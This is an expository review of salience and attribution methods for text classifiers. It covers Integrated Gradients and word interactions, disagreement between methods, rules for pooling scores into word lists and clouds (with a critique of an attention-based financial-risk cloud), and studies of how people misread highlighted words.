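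The Integrated Gradients score also depends on the reference text, where the path starts. If that text already contains "awful", Integrated Gradients gives "dreadful" a score of 0, just as deletion does. In this example, the two methods give different scores only because they compare the text with different alternatives.

Real classifiers rarely have gradients of exactly zero, but their outputs often level off once there is plenty of evidence, which researchers call saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function f = 1 − exp(−5x). Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. A gradient list can therefore miss words in the texts where the evidence is strongest.

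### Why one word can't carry the score of "not good"

Integrated Gradients handles redundant words sensibly, but it still gives each word a single number. This is a problem for phrases like "not good". Let x₁ stand for "not" and x₂ for "good", and suppose that a classifier's positive-sentiment score is

f = x₂ − 2x₁x₂

"Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. Along the path from an empty text to "not good", the gradient for "good" falls steadily from 1 to −1, so it averages 0, while the gradient for "not" averages −1. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes the whole score to "not" and none to "good", although the phrase wouldn't be negative without "good". Gradient times input gives "good" −1 and "not" −2, which add up to −3, but the phrase scores −1.

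Neither result shows that "good" is positive by itself and negative after "not". No two scores, one for each word, could show this, because it depends on both words together. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed such interactions.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends the method to pairs of words by applying Integrated Gradients a second time, to the scores themselves. This measures how much each word's score depends on every other word. In the example, "good" gets +0.5 for itself, "not" gets −0.5 for itself, and the pair gets −1. The zero for "good" is the sum of its own +0.5 and its half of the pair's score, −0.5.

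Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, called it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network called it negative with 97.6% confidence. Scores for pairs of words help explain the difference. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, even though "bad" alone scored negative. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". DistilBERT had also learned that "painfully" next to "funny" is praise.

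In the worst case, two words each raise the output alone but cancel each other out when they appear together. Janizek and colleagues showed that Integrated Gradients then gives an input with both features the same scores as an input with neither. A list would contain neither word, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the classifier reacts to them.

Parts of a network can specialize in such phrases. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) used a method related to Integrated Gradients to score the filters inside a sentiment network instead of its input words. Three filters were important for "this is not good" and responded to the pair "not good". They also responded to other sentences with negation or faint praise, and to some sentences with neither. A salient-word list would have to attribute these filters' effect to "not" and "good" separately.

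Pair scores are hard to turn into a list, though. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and most would occur too rarely in a collection to be worth averaging.

### Settings that change the ranking

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how much the choice of score matters. Four methods were applied to a BERT classifier's decision about a film-review sentence containing "eastwood". The gradient norm ranked "eastwood" highest of all the tokens, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain actors' names with good or bad reviews could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method used.

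Some of this conflict may be apparent, because the methods treat sign differently. Gradient times input and LIME produce signed scores, so their lowest-ranked token can be the one that counts most against the predicted class. The gradient norm ignores sign and would rank the same token high. But Integrated Gradients is also signed, and it ranked "eastwood" in the middle.

The norm and the dot product can give different results. For example, suppose input vectors have only two entries and f is the score for the negative class.

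| Word | Input vector | Gradient | Gradient norm | Mean of gradient entries | Gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| film | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| awful | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 3 |

The norm ranks "film" first, while the other two scores rank "awful" first. The output is very sensitive to some changes in the vector for "film", but shrinking that vector towards zero would initially make no difference because the effects of its two entries cancel.

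The table also includes the mean of the gradient's entries, which some researchers use because it has a sign. The sign has little meaning, since the mean only measures what happens if every entry of the vector grows by the same amount. Bastings and colleagues compared the mean with the norm by planting artificial tokens that determined the label, so they knew which token should rank first. For BERT on film-review sentences, the planted token came first in 99% of the texts when they used the norm and in about 40% when they used the mean of the same gradients.

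Researchers also have to decide which output to explain. A classifier computes a raw score for a class, called a logit, and then converts it into a probability p. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is the same for every token in a text, so it can't change the order of gradient norms within the text, but it can change the order of Integrated Gradients scores because p changes along the path. Bastings and colleagues found that switching from logits to probabilities made little difference to the simpler gradient scores, but for a BiLSTM on full film reviews, the share of planted tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked first fell from 99% to 78%.

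When a list pools scores from many texts, the choice matters even with simple gradients. The factor is about 0.01 in a text where the model is 99% sure and 0.24 in one where it is 60% sure. Scores computed from probabilities therefore give words in the second text about 24 times as much weight, other things being equal.

The reference input affects Integrated Gradients even more. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended vectors of zeros for text. They admitted that no real text looks like this, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can naturally stand in for a word that doesn't matter. Other researchers use the vector of a special token, such as the mask token, which hides words during BERT's original training, or the padding token, which fills up short texts. Bastings and colleagues tried all of these on BERT. The table shows how often Integrated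 Gradients, computed using logits, ranked a single planted token first.

| Reference input | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 29% | 59% |
| Mask token | 71% | 99% |
| Padding token | 79% | 28% |

The padding token was the best reference for sentences and the worst for full reviews, so a researcher can't use one reference for every task. With zeros as the reference, Integrated Gradients did exactly as well as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests, so averaging over the path brought no benefit. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped either.

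### What disagreement between methods means

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared rankings on a larger scale. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets, three times each, and explained each trained model's predictions on 500 texts. Besides attention, LIME and Integrated Gradients, they used DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network. They also used Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two fast approximations of SHAP that build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

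The table gives the average Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) for the two film-review datasets.

| Methods compared | BiLSTM, sentences | BiLSTM, full reviews | DistilBERT, sentences | DistilBERT, full reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
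| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The methods agree fairly well on the BiLSTM, but most of that agreement disappears on DistilBERT, where a tau of 0.05 is little better than chance. Agreement on the BiLSTM is also weaker for tasks with pairs of sentences, where tau for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is between 0.25 and 0.50.

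These results weaken the case against attention that Jain and Wallace based on its low correlation with gradients. If the alternatives also disagree with one another, a low correlation can't show that attention is the unreliable method. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using agreement between methods as a test.

Neely and colleagues also point out that tau can make two explanations look more different than they are. In one film-review sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", but the average tau was 0.01 because the methods ordered the remaining words differently. However, they cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared only the top features and still found widespread disagreement.

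Whether disagreement means that some method is wrong depends on whether the methods were trying to measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey's survey classifies methods by the choices that define them:

- what it means for a word to be absent (SHAP)
- which reference input to compare with, and which path to take from it (Integrated Gradients)
- which altered versions of a text count as close to it (LIME and deletion)
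- what quantity to pass backwards from layer to layer (layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT)

They argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share these choices. On this view, the conflict over "eastwood" is unsurprising because the methods measure different things. Even two well-founded methods with the same reference can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. For the inputs 1 and 3, with zeros as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because raising the 3 further would change nothing. The game-theory rule behind SHAP splits the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both numbers are present. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

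This defence doesn't explain every result in the table. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate SHAP scores, yet their rankings on DistilBERT are almost unrelated, so at least one must be a poor approximation there. Sarpong and Commey note that Deep-SHAP is exact only for simple networks and is a rule of thumb for others, and that the proven link between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients doesn't extend to networks with attention or with connections that skip layers. DistilBERT has both. The choice of reference may also have contributed. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, which did badly for BERT on full film reviews in tests by Bastings and colleagues.

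Sarpong and Commey suggest a procedure for telling these cases apart. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as whole words. The researcher then checks that the methods use the same references and define absence the same way. Finally, the researcher reruns each method with more steps or samples to see how much of the difference is approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

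If each method measures something different, a word list's heading "words that the model relies on" is too vague to be true or false. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what papers that use such scores should report. It includes the output explained, the units scored, the reference input, the number of steps or samples, and whether the researchers kept the signs or took absolute values. A caption such as "top 20 words by Integrated Gradients" omits almost all of this.

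Neely and colleagues instead suggest trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit their intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. Judging by intuition favors plausible explanations, so it would have counted against the header words that exposed the fault in the atheism classifier.

### Word clouds made from gradients

In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) made word clouds from gradient scores for RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on film-review sentences. For each predicted class, they added up every token's scores across all the sentences, gave extra weight to tokens that are rare in a sample of 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and drew the top 50 tokens.

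The clouds for negative reviews contained mostly negative words, but some methods also produced "pokemon". The clouds for positive reviews contained "menace", "dreadful" and "stupid", depending on the method. Hou and Castanon counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in both clouds.

| Method | Tokens in both clouds | Words among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 3 | slick, pokemon |
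| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the text | 6 | pokemon, creepy, shameless, dreadful, painfully |
| Integrated Gradients (10 steps) | 5 | dumb, creepy, stupid, tedious |
| Hou and Castanon's own method | 0 | none |

(Each of the three gradient methods also had one shared token that isn't a word.)

A word like "dreadful" could rank high for positive reviews for several reasons. An unsigned score can be high because the word counted against the prediction, in a review that the model still called positive. The word may have been part of a phrase that reversed its meaning. The ranking may also result from using 10 steps for Integrated Gradients, which is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The extra weight for rare tokens probably raised "pokemon" in the list.

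Hou and Castanon have another explanation. They think gradients traced back to the input pick up a lot of information about grammar and word order from the early layers. Their own method computes gradient scores at a middle layer, then translates them back into tokens using the part of the original RoBERTa that guesses hidden words. It produced no shared tokens for film reviews. But it also sets negative scores to zero, which by itself would tend to keep words that count against a class out of that class's cloud, and it ran on a smaller version of RoBERTa than the other three methods did. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences removed the overlap.

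The overlap was much larger on news articles, which the classifier sorted into world, sports, business and science. With Integrated Gradients, about half of the top 50 tokens for world news were also among the top 50 for sports. The shared tokens included "Reuters", "Wednesday", "yesterday" and "ASHINGTON", a piece of "WASHINGTON". With a sampled version of SHAP, 20 tokens were in both lists. With Hou and Castanon's method, there were again no shared tokens.

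Hou and Castanon also hid tokens in order of their scores and measured the classifier's average accuracy as more of the text disappeared. A lower average means that the method found tokens the classifier needed. On the news articles, the average was 0.661 for Integrated Gradients, 0.739 for their own method and 0.841 for a random order. Integrated Gradients was therefore better at finding the tokens the classifier depended on, even though most readers would prefer the lists without "ASHINGTON". Hou and Castanon suspect that hiding tokens like these produces texts so unlike normal news that accuracy would fall anyway. On film reviews, their own method did better, at 0.609, while Integrated Gradients, at 0.756, was only slightly better than the random order, at 0.770, though that comparison again mixes two sizes of model.

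## What happens when scores from many texts are combined into one list?

A salience score belongs to one occurrence of a word in one text. A common word can have thousands of scores in a collection, and these must be combined into a single number to rank the word in a list. How they are combined can determine which words rank highest, even if every individual score is right.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise complaints among its customers' messages. In each message that the classifier calls a complaint, some method marks every word as important to the decision or not. Three of the words have these counts:

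| Word | Occurrences | Times marked important |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the | 5,000 | 100 |
| refund | 120 | 80 |
| zipline | 1 | 1 |

Most people would expect "refund" to top the list. One common pooling rule puts "the" first, and another puts "zipline" first.

### Four pooling rules

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) compares four rules for counts like these. The marks come from Anchor, a method by the inventors of LIME. To test a word, Anchor keeps it in place, masks other words at random and uses a small language model to fill the gaps with plausible replacements. If the classifier's decision stays the same in a large enough share of these altered texts, the word is an anchor. When the decision on a text hardly ever changes, every word in it passes this test, which is one reason that even "the" can be marked.

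Let A⁺ be the number of times a word is an anchor in texts assigned to the class, and A⁻ the number of times it occurs there without being one. The rules are:

summed rule = √A⁺

average rule = A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)

entropy rule = √A⁺ × (1 − E)

probabilistic rule = (1/α) × A⁺/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻/ΣA⁻

E measures how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes, from 0 for the most concentrated word to 1 for the most evenly spread. The sums ΣA⁺ and ΣA⁻ run over all words, and the researcher chooses α between 0 and 1. If the three words were the whole vocabulary and α were 0.5, their scores would be as follows.

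| Word | Summed | Average | Probabilistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | **10** | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| refund | 8.9 | 0.67 | **0.88** |
| zipline | 1 | **1.0** | 0.01 |

The summed rule comes from the original LIME paper. Its square root narrows the gaps between words but doesn't change their order. A method that marks "the" on only 2% of 5,000 chances still marks it 100 times, which is more often than it marks "refund", so "the" ranks higher.

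The average rule divides a word's marks by the number of chances it had to get one, which puts "the" last. But a word that occurs once and happens to get a mark has a perfect score. Large collections contain many words that occur only once, so the ones that get a mark can easily fill the whole list.

The average and entropy rules come from *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019). The entropy rule keeps the sum but lowers the scores of words that matter to several classes. If "the" also had 100 marks among messages that aren't complaints, its importance would be spread evenly between the two classes, E would be 1 and its score would fall to zero. "Refund", with marks only among complaints, would keep its score of 8.9 and come first. But Mor and colleagues found that most words were anchors in at most one class. E is then close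 to 0 for nearly every word, and the entropy rule gives almost the same list as the summed rule.

The probabilistic rule, devised by Mor and colleagues, treats some of the marks as mistakes. It assumes that a mark is genuine with probability α and otherwise falls on a word drawn from the background, which it estimates from the unmarked occurrences. It then subtracts the background's expected share of the marks. In the example, "the" has 55% of all marks (100 of 181) but 99% of all unmarked occurrences (4,900 of 4,940). With α at 0.5, its score is 2 × 0.55 − 0.99 = 0.11. "Refund" has 44% of the marks and under 1% of the unmarked occurrences, so the subtraction barely lowers its score.

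The result depends on α. In this example, "refund" comes first when α is below about 0.89. Above that, the rule gives the marks so much weight that "the" returns to the top. Below about 0.45, "the" drops to last place. Scores can be negative, so Mor and colleagues smooth them into probabilities, which leaves the order unchanged.

### Which rule works best?

Mor and colleagues tested the rules on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using two collections of tweets labelled by sentiment and two of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or not. They deleted each rule's top words from the texts of a class and measured how far the model's probability for that class fell. The average rule did worst. The other three performed similarly, though deleting the probabilistic rule's first few words had the largest effect. BERT and a logistic regression gave similar results.

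An earlier test by van der Linden and colleagues had nearly the opposite result. They pooled LIME scores for a recurrent network that classified the sentiment of review sentences and for a convolutional network trained on 20 Newsgroups. Deleting words by the summed rule worked only slightly better than deleting random words, and the first few deletions worked no better. The average rule did much better on both tasks, and the entropy rule did best on the newsgroup posts.

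The two tests delete different words, which probably explains much of the conflict. Van der Linden and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary, then removed from each text whichever of its words ranked highest. Under the summed rule, that is usually a word like "the", and removing it changes little. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 words on the list, so texts containing none of them stayed the same. A list full of words like "zipline" fails this test because hardly any texts contain them. The average rule can therefore be good at finding words that matter when they occur and still produce a poor list of the words behind most decisions.

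The lists themselves look very different. These are the top ten words for toy reviews that the classifier considered genuine:

| Rule | Top ten words |
| --- | --- |
| Summed | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health |
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price |

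For positive tweets about the coronavirus, the summed rule ranked "corona" fifteenth, while the probabilistic rule ranked it around 750th.

Mor and colleagues prefer the probabilistic lists, although their deletion test showed little difference between these and the summed lists. They judged the lists by how they read, which tests their plausibility. If the classifier responds to "to" and "this", omitting those words makes the list tidier but less faithful to the classifier.

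Mor and colleagues have better evidence that some individual words influence the classifier. They wrote short sentences containing top-ten words and added them to every text of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". In a similar sentence, "disappointed" lowered accuracy by 32% and "unsatisfied" by only 2%. Because they picked the words and wrote the sentences by hand, the results show that the list contains some strong cues, but not how many.

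Settings that save computing time can also change a list. The public version of Anchor took almost two days to run on 10,000 texts. Mor and colleagues cut this to minutes, partly by accepting less certain marks for individual words. The faster versions usually produced lists that shared about 80% of their words with the full version's list, so about four words in a list of 20 depended on the time-saving settings.

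### What a single number hides

Anchor's marks have no sign, but many salience scores do, and opposite signs can cancel out when the scores are averaged. Suppose "cheap" scores +0.4 in fifty reviews that praise a bargain and −0.4 in fifty that complain about flimsy plastic. Its average is zero, so it won't appear on a list ranked by average score, although it affected a hundred decisions. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, which puts "cheap" on the list but doesn't show which class it makes more likely.

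The popular SHAP software ranks features by their average absolute value by default. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten experienced developers, mostly SHAP users, who all relied on such rankings. Some pointed out that the ranking misses rare features that have a large influence when present. The average can also hide that a model treats one group of people differently from the rest.

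Okeson and colleagues suggest also looking at other statistics, such as the range, which is a feature's highest score minus its lowest. A large range means the feature had a strong effect on at least some cases. When they showed seven developers rankings by four statistics, the developers became less sure that they understood the model, because they saw how much its behaviour varied. The developers also worried about how long the comparison would take. These studies used tables of data about people, such as age and income, where every person has a value for every feature.

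Because most words are absent from most texts, "average score" can mean the average over all texts, with zero for those that don't contain the word, or the average over the word's occurrences. The first divides every word's total by the same number, so it favours frequent words, as the summed rule does. The second is the average rule, which favours rare words. A caption such as "words with the highest mean SHAP value" could describe either.

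Scores from different texts may not be comparable. The average attention weight is 0.1 in a text of ten words and 0.002 in a text of 500, so adding up the weights favours words from short texts. Van der Linden and colleagues note that LIME's weights also depend on the text's length and the classifier's confidence. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) deals with this by rescaling each text's scores to the same overall size before pooling them. But every text then counts equally, including those in which no word made much difference.

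A list also has only one entry for each word, even if the classifier treats that word differently in different contexts. Ebert and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, and the trained model gave a probability of 0.85 that "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" was toxic. But when they grouped the test comments containing "gay" by their salient words, some groups consisted of non-toxic comments in which words like "homosexual" and "LGBT" also scored high. A pooled score for "gay" would mix these comments with the others.

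Negation has the same problem, because the scores for "good" alone and in "not good" are combined into one number. "Not" may rank high, as it did for the toy reviews, but the list doesn't show what it negated. Ebert and colleagues ask whether a high score for "not" means that a model ignores the context whenever the word is present. They acknowledge that their method discards word order and so can't detect patterns that depend on it.

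Lists of single words work even less well for models that compare two texts, such as search engines that match a query with a document, because a word's importance then depends heavily on the other text. Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2024) therefore list pairs of words in *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation*. For the query word "car", their list scores "vehicle" at 0.68, "ford" at 0.38 and "honda" at 0.28. These scores led them to discover that search models favour some car brands over others. They had to train a second network to score a billion possible pairs, of which they kept 553,864.

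### Words removed along the way

Researchers often filter out stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of", before ranking the rest. This removes "the" in the complaints example, but many stop-word lists also include "not". Mor and colleagues print a second list for the genuine toy reviews, without stop words. It begins with "small", "broke" and "disappointed" and omits "not" and "but", the top two words in the first list, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the classifier responds to negation. A few ordinary words also differ between the lists, so the filter may not be the only change.

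Minimum counts are a common remedy for the average rule's bias towards rare words. Mor and colleagues tried dropping words that occur fewer than five times. This would remove "zipline", but a word that occurs five times and is marked each time would still outrank "refund". A higher minimum helps more but is more likely to remove a rare word that decides some cases.

Some methods also apply a cut-off within each text. For most of their analyses, Ebert and colleagues kept only the five highest-scoring tokens per text. A word that ranked sixth in every text would therefore have a pooled score of zero, but every text of five or more tokens would contribute five, even if none of them mattered much.

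Pooling may treat each piece of a split word as a separate word. A piece that occurs in several words then collects scores from all of them, and the words themselves may never appear on the list. Adding up the pieces' scores restores whole words but can favour long, unusual ones, which tend to have more pieces. Sometimes the fragment itself explains the prediction. The toxicity classifier flagged the harmless comment "fine with me . ck", and Ebert and colleagues traced this to training comments in which "ck" was the end of a disguised swear word.

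### A pooled list that beat word counts

Despite these problems, pooling can find words that strongly affect a classifier. Ebert and colleagues used gradient norms to make a word list for the toxic class. They took the top five tokens in each toxic training comment, rescaled the scores, averaged them over all toxic comments, and kept the ten highest-scoring words that occurred at least 20 times.

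They compared this list with ten words chosen without a model, by pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI is the logarithm of how much more likely a comment is to be toxic if it contains the word. A third list contained 13 identity terms from earlier research on bias in toxicity classifiers. The researchers inserted each word at a random place in 10,000 non-toxic comments and masked it wherever it occurred in 8,858 toxic ones.

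| List | Average rise in toxic probability when inserted | Average fall when masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled gradient scores | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| PMI | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The pooled gradient list did better than the word-count baseline, PMI, in both tests, and inserting a single word from it often changed the prediction a lot. But some of its advantage over PMI may come from the pooling rule rather than the gradients. PMI depends only on the share of a word's comments that are toxic, so, like the average rule, it ranks a word found in 20 comments as high as one found in 2,000 if all of those comments are toxic. The gradient list came from an average over all toxic comments, which favours frequent words. A fairer baseline would use word counts but require more evidence for rare words.

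Researchers who compare groups of texts by counting words have the same problem, and they have developed such baselines. In *Fightin' Words* (2008), Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn studied how to pick out the words that distinguish political opponents. Their best-known measure adds background counts to both groups, compares the odds of a word in each, and divides the difference by its estimated error. A word can't score high if it occurs only once or is equally common in both groups.

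### A word cloud of financial risk

*Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (Tan and Kok, 2025) describes every step in making a word cloud from attention weights, so readers can work out what each step does. The classifier, TinyXRA, reads the part of a US company's annual report in which managers discuss its results and prospects, and predicts how risky the company's shares will be over the following year. Tan and Kok use four measures of risk. The first is the standard deviation of the daily returns, after subtracting what general market movements explain. The other three describe whether the returns are lopsided, how often they are extreme, and how they compare with the size of the losses. For each measure, the classifier gives every report a score, and Tan and Kok sort the year's reports into low (30%), middle (40%) and high (30%) groups.

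TinyXRA turns each sentence into a vector using a small version of BERT, mixes in information from the other sentences, and averages the sentence vectors using attention. A word therefore has two weights, one within its sentence and one for the sentence within the report. The cloud for each risk group takes four steps:

1. Multiply each word's attention weight by the weight of its sentence.
2. In each report, keep the 30% of tokens with the highest products, then remove stop words and punctuation.
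3. Add up the products for each word over all reports in the group.
4. Subtract the word's highest total in either of the other groups, and drop the word if the result is zero or less.

The result of the last step sets the font size. In symbols, if T(w, g) is the total for word w in group g, then

size(w, g) = T(w, g) − the larger of T(w, h) for the other two groups h

The third step uses the summed rule, so frequent words have an advantage. The fourth is meant to leave only words distinctive of one group, but it compares groups of different sizes. For 2022, the low and high groups have 1,283 reports each and the middle group has 1,711. Suppose a word such as "company" gets an average score of 0.01 per report in every group. Its total is then 12.83 in the low and high groups and 17.11 in the middle group. The subtraction removes it from the low and high clouds but gives it a size of 4.28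 in the middle one, although it is no more typical of medium risk than of low or high risk. Dividing each total by the number of reports in the group would prevent this, but the recipe doesn't include that step.

Subtracting totals also favours frequent words. A word with totals of 1,000 and 900 in two groups gets a size of 100, while a word with totals of 60 and 0 gets 60, even though the second word appears in only one group. *Classy words*, a programming notebook based on the work of Monroe and colleagues, advises against plain differences in frequency for this reason.

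#### The same cloud with random weights

The recipe would produce sensible clouds even if the attention weights had nothing to do with the words. Imagine replacing every product in the first step with a random number, drawn in the same way for every word. Each occurrence then has the same chance of surviving the cut-off in the second step. Let m be the average contribution of an occurrence, counting those below the cut-off as zero. A word that occurs n times in a group has an expected total of m × n, so

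size(w, g) ≈ m × (occurrences in g − the larger number of occurrences in another group)

Suppose "dividend" occurs 9,000 times in the low-risk reports, 4,000 times in the middle group and 1,000 times in the high-risk reports. With random weights, its expected size in the low-risk cloud is 5,000m. If the standard deviation of the contributions is twice their average, the typical error is 2m × √(9,000 + 4,000), or about 230m, so chance has little effect on such a frequent word. As one would hope, "dividend" would be large in the low-risk cloud and absent from the other two.

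A cloud made this way would still depend on the classifier, because the groups come from its predictions. But it would only show which words are typical of the reports in each group. Any other classifier that sorted the reports into the same groups would produce nearly the same cloud, even if it relied on different words.

The prominent words in Tan and Kok's cloud for low-risk companies in 2023 include "rental", "deposits", "loans", "interest", "estate" and "dividend". Tan and Kok connect these words to that year's high interest rates, which they say made investors prefer companies with steady income, and they count the match as strong support for their method. But banks and property companies use these words in any year. If the classifier puts many such companies in the low-risk group, their vocabulary will fill the cloud whether or not attention contributes.

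Tan and Kok mention some problems with their clouds. The tokenizer may split "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty", which the cloud shows as separate pieces. They also say the raw attention weights often highlight function words and punctuation. The second step removes these, so readers don't see how much of the attention went to them.

#### The deletion test and the word-count model

To test whether the attention weights are faithful, Tan and Kok removed a growing percentage of the highest-weighted words from each report and measured the classifier's performance. Performance fell in every year from 2018 to 2024 and for all four measures of risk, steeply at first and then more slowly. They conclude that attention reliably identifies the content that drives the predictions.

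This test needs a comparison with deleting the same number of random words. An average report has about 14,000 tokens, so even a 10% cut removes about 1,400, and performance might well fall whichever tokens are removed. The appendix charts the results for each measure and year, averaged over five training runs, but neither the text nor the captions mention a random control. Performance falls steeply at the start, as would be expected if the top words matter most, but without the control there is no way to tell how much of the fall is due to attention.

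The test also removes different words from those in the cloud. It removes the most attended words in each report, whereas the cloud is made by pooling across reports and subtracting between groups. Even a perfect result would only support the weights within single reports, and the cloud could still be misleading.

Tan and Kok also trained a simple classifier on tf-idf weights, which ignore word order. For the standard deviation of returns in 2022, its F1 score was 75.8, against 75.1 for TinyXRA. It was also slightly ahead in 2018 and 2021, while TinyXRA led in the other four years, most clearly in 2020, by 67.6 to 63.9. For the measure that compares returns with losses, TinyXRA had a much larger lead in 2022, 48.5 to 32.1. Over all measures and years, Tan and Kok calculate that TinyXRA's advantage is 0.22 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention.

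The similar F1 scores show that word frequencies alone carry most of the information needed to sort the reports by the standard deviation of their returns, but they don't prove that the two classifiers rely on the same words. Tan and Kok write that their clouds are more "risk-aware" than ones based on tf-idf, but they don't print a tf-idf cloud for comparison.

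## How do readers misread highlighted words and word clouds?

People can misread a list even when every score is right and the pooling is fair. Someone looking at a faithful word cloud may overlook a small word in its corner, or assume that a strange word got there by accident. Better scores can't prevent these mistakes, because they come from how people read the display.

Researchers have studied such errors mostly with highlighted sentences and ordinary word clouds, and much less with pooled lists from classifiers.

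### Same colour, different importance

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people see the importance a highlight is meant to show. They told 50 crowdworkers that a model was judging the sentiment of sentences from reviews. Each participant saw 150 sentences whose words were highlighted in red, more strongly for higher salience scores. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

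Schuff and colleagues coloured the words using random scores, drawn afresh for each participant, instead of scores from a model. A word's colour therefore did not depend on its length or meaning. If people had gone by colour alone, length and meaning would not have affected their ratings.

They analysed 7,442 ratings with a generalised additive mixed model, which predicts a rating by adding up a separate curve for each property of the word and its sentence. The model also adjusts for participants who rate everything highly. The table lists the properties that had a significant effect. A larger F, the test statistic, means stronger evidence that a property affects ratings after accounting for the others.

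| Property | F | Effect on ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of colour | 728.9 | Higher for stronger colours |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | 4.4 | Higher if the other words were paler |
| Word length | 4.2 | Rose up to about eight letters, then fell |
| Order of display | 2.1 | Rose over the 150 sentences |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | Lower in longer sentences |
| Sentiment of the word | 1.6 | Higher for strongly positive or negative words |

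Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. The other effects probably matter most when two words have similar scores.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words seemed more important because they had a larger coloured area. Their explanation for the effect of sentiment is that participants couldn't easily judge what had mattered to the model, so they partly answered the easier question of what would have mattered to themselves.

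The participants' comments support this explanation. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Another gave a pale surname a 1 and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". These participants may have seen the colours correctly but not believed them. Their doubts were justified because the scores were random. But a real classifier can depend on punctuation or names, and the same doubts would then lead people to dismiss a correct explanation.

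Two further studies tested whether the effects were general. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. In the other, 60 people saw English review sentences coloured by real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length affected ratings in both. Sentence length and display order again affected ratings in the German study, but not in the Integrated Gradients study. Capital letters also raised ratings only in the German study. The rank of the colour affected ratings only in the Integrated Gradients study.

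The study with real scores also compared the ordinary highlights with two alternatives. One replaced the colours with a bar chart above the sentence, so that a long word got no more coloured area than a short one, and this removed the effect of word length. The other made words paler if the curves from the first study predicted that people would overrate them, and redder if the curves predicted that people would underrate them. With these adjustments, ratings no longer drifted upwards over the session, but word length distorted them in a different way. Neither display corrected most of the other effects, including that of the colour's rank.

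### Neighbouring words

People read "New York" as one name, but a highlight gives "New" and "York" separate colours. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of one word changes how important the next one seems. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and told participants that a model was deciding whether each was factual. Of the 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model.

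Both groups' ratings again depended on word length, display order, capital letters and the word's grammatical role, but sentence length and the colour's rank had no significant effect in the group with random scores. The effect of word length is the best-supported bias, since it has appeared in five sets of ratings.

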